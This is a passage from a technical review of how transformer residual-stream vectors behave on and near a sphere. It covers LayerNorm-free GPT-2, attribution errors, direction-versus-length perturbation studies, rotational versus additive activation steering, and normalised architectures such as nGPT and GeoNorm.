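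The loss of the confidence neurons can explain only part of the overconfidence. Entropy fell by about 12 per cent in the LN-free GPT-2 medium, but by only about 3 per cent when Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three neurons in the original. In GPT-2 small, disabling the top three in the control model brought its entropy down to the LN-free level, but the LN-free model's loss was still about 0.06 higher. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the attention and MLP layers may cope less well with inputs of varying length. At the conference, they still listed the cause as an open question.

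GPT-2 XL is an exception to several of these results. Its confidence neurons have roughly a tenth of the effect of those in GPT-2 small, and they raise confidence instead of lowering it. Removing LayerNorm reduced its entropy only from 2.396 to 2.381, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it more, to 2.358. The calibration error rose from 0.022 to 0.025. Apart from the three failed sequences, confidence changed least in GPT-2 XL, the largest LN-free model.

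### Retraining and the original model

An LN-free model shows that a transformer of GPT-2's size can predict text nearly as well with constant scales. The original GPT-2 did use scales that differ between tokens, however. Its confidence neurons relied on them, and the model broke when constants replaced all the scales without retraining, though some of that damage may have come from the first token, whose scale is far from the average. Constants were good enough only after hundreds of fine-tuning steps had changed the weights and the lengths of the stream vectors.

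In LN-free models, the length of the stream vector affects a layer's input, so doubling the vector doubles the input, apart from the bias. LN placed the input exactly on a sphere by construction. Without it, the input stays near a sphere only if the model has learned to keep all tokens at roughly the same length. The three sequences that GPT-2 XL failed on illustrate the danger of depending on this learned behaviour.

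In one respect, though, the LN-free models support the sphere approximation. Their stream vectors have fairly similar lengths at each layer, and their loss is nearly as low as before normalisation was removed. Large differences in length between tokens, like the sevenfold one at the first position, are evidently not needed to predict text this well, although they are still part of how the original model works. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution in using an LN-free model as a stand-in for the original, because their internals are similar but not identical.

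Later work on removing normalisation during training also found that something has to control the stream's length. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) gradually turns all the internal normalisations into fixed linear maps, on one schedule for the whole model. By default, the method keeps the final normalisation to anchor the scale, but it can remove that too if an additional loss holds the scale to a fixed target.

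Anchoring the length of the final vector is useful because a model without the final normalisation can make all its predictions more confident just by increasing that length. The auxiliary loss for GPT-2 would not prevent this, because it makes the tokens' lengths equal to their current average but leaves that average able to change. This might be another reason for the overconfidence, though nobody seems to have tested it.

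### Attribution in the LN-free models

Removing LN from GPT-2 small reduced the error of direct logit attribution from 49 per cent to exactly zero. Fine-tuning alone did not reduce the error, which was 58 per cent in the control model. The error is zero because, with a constant scale, the attribution and the direct effect have the same formula. This helps anyone studying the LN-free models, but it doesn't make attributions in the original GPT-2 any more accurate.

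Researchers had expected attribution patching to improve as well. A gradient taken through normalisation ignores changes parallel to the residual stream vector, which causes large errors when the whole vector is replaced. Suppose the vector (5, 0) becomes (0, 5) and the normalised length is 1. The true output changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the gradient predicts (1, 1) because it includes the effect of adding the new component but not of removing the old one. With a constant scale, the estimate for this step would be exact.

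Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They replaced the stream vector before each block, where attribution patching is known to be inaccurate, and compared its estimates with the results of real activation patching. The estimates were no more accurate for the LN-free model than for the control. The difference averaged −0.026 over the layers (standard deviation 0.082), where positive numbers would favour the LN-free model. The test covers one task in the smallest GPT-2 model, but at least in that setting, most of the error must come from the other nonlinear operations, the MLP neurons and the softmax in attention.

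John Hewitt makes a more general argument in his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Researchers often say that the residual stream is linear and use this to justify adding vectors to it or reading predictions from its middle layers. Hewitt asks what it is linear in. It is linear in the earlier contributions, because it is their sum, but this is little help in predicting the effect of an intervention. If a researcher adds a vector v at one layer, every later layer receives a different input and may make a different contribution, so the final vector does not simply change by v.

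Normalisation is only one cause of attribution errors. For example, a stream might have a single coordinate x, no normalisation, and a layer that adds max(0, x − 2) to x. At x = 1 the layer adds nothing, so the result is 1. Raising x by 0.5 raises the result by 0.5, but raising x by 2 raises it by 3, because the layer becomes active. Estimating the second rise from the gradient at x = 1 gives 2, which is wrong even though the update is additive throughout.

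Hewitt also points out that networks without residual connections are linear in the same trivial sense, because each vector is a weighted sum of all earlier layer outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest.

One step in his argument does not apply to GPT-2. He writes the MLP layer with a normalisation on its output, and concludes that its contribution isn't even linear in its neurons' activations. That is true of models that normalise layer outputs, such as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. In a Pre-Norm model like GPT-2, the MLP layer's contribution is exactly a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, plus a constant, which lets Stolfo and colleagues assign each neuron a fixed output vector. The activations are still nonlinear functions of the stream, so his main conclusion holds.

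Hewitt accepts only one useful linear relation, which is at the end of the network. The log-probabilities there are linear in the last layer's vector, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. In the original GPT-2, this holds for the final vector only after normalisation. In an LN-free model, it also holds for the stream vector itself, but only after the last block. Hewitt grants that adding vectors at earlier layers often changes a model's behaviour as intended, but he argues that this has to be shown by experiment for each method because the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

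## Changing direction and changing length: perturbation and steering experiments

Researchers can test whether a model depends more on the direction or the length of its stream vectors by changing one while holding the other fixed. The two changes must be comparable in size, because in any model a 60° turn would probably do more damage than a 1 per cent change in length.

### Turning and rescaling by the same distance

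Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, made the two changes comparable by moving each vector the same Euclidean distance δ. Write r for the vector's length. Rescaling multiplies the vector by 1 + δ/r or 1 − δ/r, which keeps its direction. Turning keeps its length and rotates it towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2r²)).

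With r = 20 and δ = 5, rescaling changes the length to 25 or 15, and turning rotates the vector by 14.4°.

In a Pre-Norm model, turning the residual vector should do more damage than rescaling it. Turning changes the direction the next layer receives, while rescaling leaves the layer's input the same up to ε. Rescaling matters only because later contributions turn a longer vector less. For example, a perpendicular contribution of length 3 turns a vector of length 20 by 8.5°, one of length 15 by 11.3° and one of length 25 by 6.8°. Changing the length from 20 to 15 or 25 therefore leaves the final direction less than 3° off, while a turn that moves the tip of the vector by the same distance leaves it about 14° off.

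### Loss and grammar in Pythia-410M

Vardhan and Teja ran their main experiments on Pythia-410M, a 24-layer LayerNorm model whose stream vectors typically have lengths of 15 to 25 in the layers they changed. They perturbed every token's vector at each layer from 8 to 15, using displacements from 1 to 20 and five random seeds. They measured loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences and grammatical accuracy on 200 minimal pairs of sentences from the BLiMP benchmark. In each pair, the model should give a higher probability to the sentence with correct subject–verb agreement. The unperturbed model had a loss of 4.107 and an accuracy of 89.5 per cent.

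| Displacement | Added loss, rescaling | Added loss, turning | Accuracy, rescaling | Accuracy, turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | – | – |

At a displacement of 1, turning added 42.9 times as much loss as rescaling. The exact ratio is uncertain because rescaling added only 0.009 to the loss, with a standard error of 0.002. At a displacement of 5, the ratio was 5.4. Rescaling reduced grammatical accuracy more than turning did, however. At a displacement of 5, rescaling lowered it by 20.4 percentage points and turning lowered it by 1.6, which is within the sampling error for 200 pairs.

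Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly different functions, with length mattering more for syntax. The loss results agree with the geometry, but the grammar results are much harder to interpret. Changing direction with a displacement of 10 raises the loss to about 11.2, which is worse than the 10.8 a model would get by giving all of its roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability. Yet the model still gets 77 per cent of the grammar pairs right.

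This is possible because loss depends on the probability of every token, whereas accuracy depends only on which of two nearly identical sentences is more probable. Suppose the correct sentence has a log-probability 1 nat higher than the incorrect one. A perturbation that lowers both log-probabilities by 40 nats greatly increases the loss but leaves the answer correct. One that lowers the correct sentence's log-probability by 3 nats and the incorrect one's by 1 hardly affects the loss but makes the answer wrong.

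The random choice between lengthening and shortening could produce this kind of difference. If the vectors of one sentence grow while those of the other shrink, the two sentences get different probabilities for reasons unrelated to grammar. Giving both sentences the same change in length would test this. Until someone runs that test, the accuracy results are weak evidence that length has a special role in syntax.

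The loss comparison is also flawed because the perturbations matched in size only where Vardhan and Teja applied them. By the last layer, perturbations of size 5 had grown to 123.8 for turning and 38.9 for rescaling. Random turns accumulate, as they go in new directions at successive layers. Eight turns of 14.4° add up to about 39° if each is perpendicular to the previous ones. Rescalings can cancel, since adding 5 to a length and then subtracting 5 restores it. At the largest displacement, rescaling can also change direction, because subtracting 20 from a vector of length 15 reverses it as well as shortening it.

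To trace the damage, Vardhan and Teja repeated the perturbed runs with some internal outputs restored from an undisturbed run. Restoring the attention outputs recovered 28.4 per cent of the added loss for turning and 15.2 per cent for rescaling. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs recovered 13.7 and 29.9 per cent respectively. They infer that direction acts partly through attention and length partly through LayerNorm. But LayerNorm doesn't pass on a pure change in length, so restoring its outputs can only undo the errors in direction that arise when layers add their contributions to vectors of the wrong length.

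They also suggest that length encodes how deep a word is in its sentence's grammatical structure. The correlation between the two was 0.14, which accounts for only 2 per cent of the variance, and it fell to 0.04 after the lengths were randomly rescaled. Random rescaling would weaken the correlation of length with almost anything.

### Other models and RMSNorm

Turning also added more loss than rescaling in two other LayerNorm models. At a displacement of 2, it added 56.8 times as much in Pythia-1.4B and 32.7 times as much in OPT-1.3B, compared with 23.2 times in Pythia-410M. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction may matter more in larger models. However, the difference between the Pythia models could instead come from using the same displacements for both. If the larger model has longer vectors, each displacement is smaller relative to them, and smaller displacements gave higher ratios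 in Pythia-410M. The attention results did not carry over to OPT-1.3B, where restoring the attention outputs helped more after rescaling than after turning.

The one RMSNorm model Vardhan and Teja tested, TinyLlama 1.1B, gave the opposite result for loss. At small displacements, rescaling did about five times as much damage as turning. They think the type of normalisation may be responsible, but RMSNorm removes length just as LayerNorm does, and the two layers produce almost the same outputs in most trained models. Another possible cause is the choice of displacement. They report vector lengths only for Pythia-410M, and if TinyLlama's vectors are much shorter, a displacement of 2 could shrink some of them to almost nothing or reverse them. Setting the displacement as a fraction of each vector's length would avoid this.

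Other RMSNorm models behave differently from TinyLlama. In Qwen3 1.7B, as described earlier, removing the tangential parts of contributions did far more damage than removing the radial parts. Guda, whose models include Llama, Mistral and Qwen, also concludes that direction affects behaviour more than magnitude does. Those experiments do not fully separate the effects of direction and length, because rescaling only part of the stream vector also changes the direction of the whole vector. But together with the steering results below, they make it unlikely that RMSNorm models in general depend more on length than on direction.

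### Adding a concept vector

Random perturbations show how well a model tolerates noise. Activation steering moves the stream in a chosen direction to change the model's behaviour. The usual method adds a vector that represents a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, while the model runs. To find this vector, researchers typically run the model on two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one group's average stream vector from the other's.

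Let u be the direction of a stream vector of length r, let s be the concept vector scaled to length one, and let c be the cosine between u and s. Adding αs, where α sets the strength, gives

new length = √(r² + 2αrc + α²),

new cosine with s = (rc + α)/√(r² + 2αrc + α²).

The same α has different effects on different tokens because both results depend on r and c. If c is negative, a small addition can shorten the vector.

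Suppose the stream has length 20 and the added concept vector is perpendicular to it and equally long. The addition turns the stream by 45°, raising its cosine with the concept from 0 to 0.71, and increases its length by 41 per cent to 28.3. A rotation can make the same 45° turn while keeping the length at 20.

The next layer receives the same input in both cases, up to ε. However, adding a perpendicular contribution of length 5 then turns the lengthened vector by 10.0° and the rotated one by 14.0°. Later layers can therefore change the steered direction more after a rotation than after an addition.

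### The case for rotation

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that rotating the residual stream vector is easier to control than adding a vector to it. The right strength for an addition depends on the length of the stream vector, which grows with depth, so a strength that works at one layer may be too weak or too strong at another. A rotation angle doesn't depend on length. They also point out that RMSNorm maps every vector to a sphere before a layer uses it, and take this to mean that direction is the basic unit of representation.

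Their method rotates vectors in a fixed plane that contains the concept direction. It acts on the output of each normalisation layer, so it changes the copy that an attention or MLP layer reads and affects the stream only through what that layer adds to it. Preserving length makes sense there, because normalisation has already removed the stream's length. However, the gain has turned the sphere into an ellipsoid, and a rotation can move a vector off it. For example, on an ellipse with semi-axes of 2 and 1, rotating (2, 0) by 90° gives (0, 2), which lies outside the ellipse.

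You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate the stream vector itself. If θ is the angle between u and s, their method moves the direction a fraction t of the way along the shortest arc on the sphere:

u′ = [sin((1 − t)θ) u + sin(tθ) s] / sin θ.

It then multiplies u′ by the original length r. In the example above, θ is 90°, so t = ½ gives the 45° turn. The method also uses a gate to set t for each token, rotating the vector more when it points away from the concept.

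On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the method raised the average multiple-choice score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 38.2 to 53.2, while the standard additive method raised it to 40.5. On generated answers, the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness was 54.6 with rotation, 49.7 with addition and 48.2 without steering. These gains might not come from the rotation, because the additive method had no gate. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) tested a rotation against a more closely matched additive update in a method that makes models safer. The rotation protected better against harmful prompts.

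*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, from July 2026, treats steering as moving vectors across a sphere from an undesired distribution to a desired one. Its method takes several small steps along the surface, choosing a new direction at each step, and restores the original length at the end. The paper justifies this on the grounds that lengths at the last token vary little between prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Euclidean version performed worse, both on the task used to fit the method and on other tasks. The paper acknowledges that the spherical assumption may not hold for every architecture or layer.

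It also tested the additive method and Spherical Steering on four models. The table shows the TruthfulQA score for generated answers and the perplexity of the output in a separate test of steering away from toxic text.

| Model | Score, unsteered | Score, addition | Score, rotation | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, addition | Perplexity, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 15.4 | 75.6 | 21.5 |
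| Mistral 7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 60.8 | 18.5 | 18.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 61.4 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 |

Rotation scored higher only in Llama and gave lower perplexity only in Falcon. Keeping the length fixed evidently does not guarantee better steering or more fluent text.

All these arguments for rotation depend on the assumption that length carries no information about the concept, so nothing is lost by leaving it unchanged. They also tend to depend on a separate assumption, that the original length is still right after a large rotation.

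### Six steering rules in seven models

Aparin and Gaintseva tested both assumptions in a June 2026 study of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The models have 1 to 70 billion parameters, and all use RMSNorm. The concepts were truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment.

They first tested whether the concept information is in the direction or the length of the stream vectors. They trained separate linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors, on the full vectors, on the same vectors scaled to length one, and on the lengths alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling the vectors changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point. Length alone never gave more than 58 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give about 50. For sentiment in film reviews, the accuracies in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct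 were 92.5 per cent with the full vectors, 92.4 per cent with the scaled vectors and 53.4 per cent with length alone.

In the Llama and Qwen models, full and scaled vectors had to give similar results because the vectors' lengths at the last prompt token vary so little. Gemma 2 9B is a better test because its vector lengths vary much more. Its probes were less accurate overall, but removing length made just as little difference.

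For the steering experiments, Aparin and Gaintseva computed each concept vector from 256 pairs of examples. They changed the stream at one layer, three quarters of the way through the network, at every token position. They compared six rules with the same concept vector:

| Rule | Sets the same cosine for every token | Keeps the original length |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | No | No |
| Add a fixed vector, then restore the length | No | Yes |
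| Add a different amount to each token | Yes | No |
| Rotate each token to a set cosine | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate each token by a set angle | No | Yes |
| Rotate to a set cosine, then rescale | Yes | No |

The amount that the third rule adds follows from the formula for the new cosine. To reach a cosine of γ, a token needs

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

This gives exactly the same direction as rotating to γ, so comparing the two isolates the effect of length.

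Aparin and Gaintseva measured the effect on the concept with TruthfulQA answers, the share of generated texts with positive sentiment, and the share without toxicity. They measured side effects with perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At small angles, addition and rotation to the same cosine gave similar results. At large angles, rotation led to much higher perplexity and a larger drop in MMLU accuracy than addition did.

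The sixth rule directly tests the effect of length. The next table compares two vectors after the same turn, one kept at its original length and one made 20 per cent longer. The turn is calculated for a vector that starts perpendicular to the concept, and a perplexity ratio of 1 means no damage.

| Target cosine | Turn | Perplexity ratio, same length | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Task change, same length | Task change, 20% longer |
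|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 points | +0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 points | +6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 30.0° | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 points | +7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 points | +4.8 points |

At a cosine of 0.7, the longer vectors reduced the damage to perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and the longest setting was best in all 70 comparisons. Task results changed little. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept, while length affects the model's stability.

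Length matters less in practice than the factor of 1.8 suggests, because a model whose perplexity has risen 83-fold isn't usable either. Steering had already produced most of its benefit at a cosine of 0.3, where the extra length made almost no difference. Direction also affected perplexity much more than length did over the ranges tested, which is further evidence against a general reversal under RMSNorm.

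The benefit of extra length at large angles has to come from later additions to the residual stream, because the next layer receives the same normalised vector at either length. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a vector of fixed length has limited capacity, so a strong concept leaves too little room for other information, but a longer vector gives the next layer no extra room.

The size of the other features could explain this. Rotating a perpendicular vector to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept shrinks everything perpendicular to the concept to 71 per cent of its former length, so later layers add their outputs to a weakened version of the original stream. An addition leaves those components at full size. Making the rotated vector 40 per cent longer would restore them, and perplexity was still falling when the vector was 20 per cent longer, the largest increase tested. At a cosine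 of 0.1, restoring them takes only 0.5 per cent more length, and the original length did best on average. These results fit the explanation but don't rule out others.

Length does not explain all the differences between the rules. Aparin and Gaintseva found that restoring the original length after adding a fixed vector made little difference, even at large average angles. Rotating every token by a set angle did much more damage than adding a fixed vector and restoring the length, although both rules preserve length.

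The first token may be part of the reason. Its vector in Llama 3.2 3B has length 594, so adding a fixed vector of length 20 turns it by less than 2°. Rotating every vector by a set angle turns the first token's as far as the others, which could disturb the attention sink. Repeating the comparison without changing the first token would show how much this matters.

Another test changed the vector's direction while keeping its length and its cosine with the concept fixed. Turning the part of the vector orthogonal to the concept by 0.2 radians (about 11°) raised perplexity by a further 22 to 23 per cent. Moving it along directions in which the stream normally varies a lot did more damage than moving it along random ones. Two edits can therefore leave the vector with the same length and the same cosine with the concept, yet damage the model to different degrees.

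### Probes and similarity measures that use only cosine

The probe results support the common practice of comparing stream vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores length. For truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, removing length loses almost no information that a linear probe can use. This may not be true of every property. Vardhan and Teja trained probes to identify parts of speech in Pythia-410M. Accuracy was 81.6 per cent with direction alone and 82.3 per cent with the full vector, but length alone still gave 29.7 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing.

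Length can affect how the model uses a property even when the property is easy to decode from direction. A probe on normalised vectors gives the same answer for two stream vectors that point in the same direction but differ in length. Those vectors can still lead to different model outputs, unless they come after the last block.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) defends angular distance by arguing that it separates meaning from the intensity of a concept and from growth with depth. Angular distance does remove overall growth, in which all components grow in the same proportion, so it is useful for comparing layers. But it doesn't remove the intensity of a single concept, because strengthening one component turns the vector. For example, if (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), its angle to the first axis falls from 53° to 34°.

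Cosines between steering vectors leave out something else. Two parallel steering vectors with lengths of 2 and 20 have a cosine of 1, but adding them to a perpendicular stream of length 20 turns it by 5.7° and 45°. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, show that similarity in direction and success in steering can come apart. They computed steering vectors for 20 human values, subtracted the average vector, scaled the results to length one and compared their cosines with a psychological theory that arranges the values in a circle. Methods that learn a vector by optimising the model's output steered about as well as methods that average contrasting examples, but their cosines hardly matched the theory. (Length still has some influence on this measure, because longer vectors count for more in the average that they subtract.)

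*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared families of candidate directions for the same concept and found that the best ones for probing differed from the best ones for steering. Where the comparison was possible, this was also true of steering by rotation, so the change in length that addition causes is not the only reason for the mismatch.

A method that ignores length when it detects features may still need it for reconstruction. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes a version that detects features by cosine alone, so rescaling its input doesn't change which features it finds. But its output has to match the original vector's length as well as its direction. Recording each vector's length alongside its cosines would preserve this information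 and add one number per vector.

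## Transformers built to stay on a sphere

In a Pre-Norm model, two stream vectors with the same direction but different lengths can lead to different outputs. This cannot happen in a model that normalises the stream itself, because the stream's length is then fixed and only its direction can vary.

### Post-Norm as an exact case

A Post-Norm transformer computes h′ = N(h + f(h)). With the gain set to one and the bias to zero, every output vector has length √d, so the directions of all the token vectors at one layer determine everything the model computes afterwards. If f(h) has radial part a and tangential part b, it turns the stream by an angle whose tangent is b/(√d + a), where √d is the same for every token at every layer.

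Gain and bias complicate this more than in a Pre-Norm model, where a researcher can fold them into the next layer's weights. In a Post-Norm model, the normalised vector also goes directly into the next addition, and folding can't remove the gain and bias from that path, so the stream lies on an ellipsoid. A vector's direction from the centre still determines its length, because a ray from the centre meets the surface only once. The bias moves the centre away from the origin, so anyone comparing directions should subtract it first.

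The ellipsoid can be very close to a sphere. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) examines ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model that uses the same weights in every layer. Its gains average 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.008, or about 2 per cent of the mean.

### How nGPT moves the stream

The normalised transformer, or nGPT, comes from four researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA. It fixes the lengths of the weight vectors as well as the stream. *nGPT* describes the computation for one token as follows:

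1. The stream h starts as a token embedding of length one.
2. The attention layer reads h directly, without a normalisation layer in front. The model rescales the layer's output to length one and calls the result h_A.
3. The stream moves part of the way towards h_A, and the model rescales it to length one again:

   h ← Norm(h + α_A ⊙ (h_A − h)).

4. The MLP layer does the same with its own output h_M and step sizes α_M.
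5. After the last block, the dot products of h with the output embeddings, which also have length one, give the logits.

Each α is a vector of learned step sizes, one per coordinate. With a step size of 0.2, the new coordinate is 80 per cent of the old one plus 20 per cent of the layer's output, before the final rescaling. If all coordinates shared one step size α, subtracting αh would only shorten the old stream, and the update would equal a Post-Norm update in which every contribution has length α/(1 − α).

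After each training step, nGPT also rescales the vectors that make up its weight matrices to length one. The dot product of the stream with a neuron's weight vector is therefore the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1.

As with the cosines in QK-Norm, this range is too narrow for a sharp softmax. nGPT therefore multiplies each token's logit by a learned factor, which averaged about 61 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Inside each attention head, it applies QK-Norm with learned factors and multiplies the scores by √d_h, whereas an ordinary transformer divides them by √d_h. It scales the MLP neurons by learned factors as well as by the factor of √d that keeps them nonlinear.

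None of these factors depends on the token, so they do not make length vary between tokens again. Most of them hardly need to be learned, since fixing the attention and MLP factors at 1 and using a single learned factor for all the logits raised the loss by only 0.4 per cent.

### How much faster nGPT trains

*nGPT* reports that normalised models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters needed about 4, 10 and 20 times fewer training tokens to reach the same loss as the baseline, at context lengths of 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens respectively. The baseline was a Pre-Norm model with RMSNorm and no QK-Norm, trained on the same data. Each nGPT step took 80 per cent longer at a context of 4,000 tokens and 60 per cent longer at 8,000, so reaching the same loss was about 5.6 and 12.5 times faster, respectively.

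Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains in an independent comparison, *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*. They trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on 5 to 70 billion tokens. nGPT learned 1.8 times as fast as a baseline without QK-Norm, but only 1.29 times as fast as one with it. Each nGPT step also took about 10 per cent longer, so it saved less than a fifth of the training time compared with the QK-Norm baseline.

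QK-Norm accounts for much of the difference. In a smaller test, adding it to an ordinary model improved the loss by 2.1 per cent, while nGPT improved it by 3.0 per cent. *nGPT* reports that removing QK-Norm from the nGPT model raises its loss by only 0.12 per cent. The two methods seem to provide some of the same benefit, so a baseline without QK-Norm makes nGPT look better than it is.

Franke and colleagues were promoting a competing design and ran each setting only once. But they tuned nGPT's learning rate separately, and their code reproduced the losses of the public nGPT code. They suggest that the data may explain the rest of the gap, because the original nGPT experiments repeated a dataset of about 9 billion tokens up to 50 times. Franke and colleagues used a context of only 2,000 tokens, so they did not test the largest claims, which concern longer contexts.

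In one ablation, they replaced the rescaling after each nGPT update with a factor computed from the step sizes alone, which is the same for every token, and performance did not suffer. Keeping the stream only approximately on a sphere was good enough, as it was in the LN-free GPT-2 models.

*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026), published in August by two of the original researchers, reports results for much larger models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. These models combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text, and each token uses only some of the MLP weights. The largest normalised model matched its unnormalised counterpart with about half as many tokens, though each training step took about 6 per cent longer. After a trillion tokens, its validation loss was 1.175, compared with 1.211 for the unnormalised model.

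Normalisation does not explain all of this speed-up, because the normalised models also used a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Loshchilov and Ginsburg acknowledge this and leave a full set of ablations to future work. They did test one component of the new optimiser on its own, and it reduced the number of tokens needed by 15 to 20 per cent. The best available estimate for large models is therefore a twofold speed-up from the whole recipe, far less than twentyfold.

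Their learning rate rule divides a constant by √d, but they had to lower the constant from 0.24 for the smaller models to 0.12 for the largest. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) changes nGPT's parametrisation so that a learning rate carries over to wider, deeper and longer-trained models.

### Interpolation and great-circle steps

The shortest path between two points on the surface of a sphere follows a great circle, a circle whose centre is the centre of the sphere. nGPT instead moves the hidden state along a straight line through the inside of the sphere, towards the layer's output, and then rescales the result back to the surface.

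With one step size for all coordinates, both methods end on the same great circle but turn the stream by different angles. If θ is the angle between the stream and the layer's output, a great-circle step of α turns the stream by αθ. Interpolating and rescaling turns it by the angle whose tangent is

α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ).

For α = 0.1, this gives:

| Angle to the layer's output | Turn, interpolated | Turn, great circle |
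|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2.9° | 3.0° |
| 90° | 6.3° | 9.0° |
| 150° | 3.5° | 15.0° |

The methods agree when the layer's output is close to the stream. The interpolated step is much too short when the two vectors are perpendicular, and even shorter when the output points in the opposite direction to the stream, because most of the movement is then through the middle of the sphere.

Training can make up for a consistent shortfall by learning a larger step size. For perpendicular vectors, α = 0.137 gives the full 9°. This may be why the choice between interpolation and great-circle steps matters little in practice. When *nGPT* switched to great-circle steps in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the loss fell by 0.08 per cent and each training step took 10 per cent longer.

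A great-circle step can also be defined by a contribution instead of a target. For a stream vector of length one and a tangential contribution of length b, the exact step turns the stream by b radians, while adding and renormalising turns it by arctan b. At b = 0.1 the two angles are 5.73° and 5.71°, but at b = 1 they are 57° and 45°. Liao uses the close agreement for small steps to treat a Post-Norm update as movement on a sphere.

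### GeoNorm

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNorm*, built a transformer from steps of this second kind. Let r be the length of the stream h, and w the tangential part of a layer's contribution, with length b. GeoNorm discards the radial part and computes

h′ = cos(θ) h + r sin(θ) w/b, with θ = αb/r.

The step size α decreases with depth, and the method caps θ at 45°. The stream's length stays exactly constant, so it doesn't need to be normalised afterwards.

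The update preserves each token's initial length but, unlike nGPT, does not make that length equal for all tokens. Unless the embeddings all have the same length, tokens move on spheres of different radii, and the same contribution turns a token on a larger sphere by a smaller angle.

Zheng and colleagues compared GeoNorm with several ways of placing normalisation layers, though not with nGPT. These are the final losses at a training length of 512 tokens:

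| Parameters | Text | Pre-Norm | Post-Norm | GeoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | Scientific papers | 1.903 | 1.924 | 1.879 |
| 125 million | Books | 3.444 | 3.486 | 3.404 |
| 350 million | Books | 3.323 | – | 3.284 |
| 1.3 billion | Books | 3.207 | – | 3.176 |

The improvement over Pre-Norm is probably real, since three Pre-Norm runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.008. But on books the improvement shrinks from 0.040 in the two smaller models to 0.031 in the largest, so the paper's claim that the advantage grows with model size does not hold for this comparison.

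The source of the improvement is less clear. Renormalising and taking a great-circle step both move the stream along the same great circle and differ only in how far. This is at odds with Zheng and colleagues' argument that renormalising distorts the direction of an update, whereas a great-circle step preserves it. The decreasing step size and the cap on the angle could therefore explain the gain. The cap matters somewhat, as the loss rose from 3.404 to 3.418 when they lowered it to 22.5°. The role of the step sizes is harder to judge, because the code in the appendix calculates the decrease they recommend but never uses it.

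They also present Post-Norm and Pre-Norm as approximations to great-circle steps. For Post-Norm, this is the agreement between b and arctan b. For Pre-Norm, they divide the stream after k layers by √(k + 1), which gives the update

x_k = √(k/(k + 1)) x_{k−1} + √(1/(k + 1)) f(N(x_{k−1})).

The two coefficients are the cosine and sine of an angle whose tangent is 1/√k, so Pre-Norm looks like a great-circle step with a fixed angle at each layer.

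The algebra is exact, but this is the true turning angle only if the stream is made of perpendicular vectors of equal length, which is not the case in GPT-2 XL. As evidence, Zheng and colleagues trained both versions of Pre-Norm and got average losses of 3.4450 and 3.4451. Two formulas for the same function should give the same loss whatever the turning angles are, so this test confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about the angles.

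### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Fixing the length also makes transformers easier to study mathematically. Geshkovski and colleagues treat the n tokens of a text as particles on the unit sphere and replace the sequence of layers with continuous time. Each token xᵢ moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = (I − xᵢxᵢᵀ) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j. This weight is proportional to exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ), so a larger β makes attention more selective. The matrix in front keeps the tangential part of the attention output, as in the earlier sections. Every token is thus pulled towards the others, most strongly towards those it already resembles.

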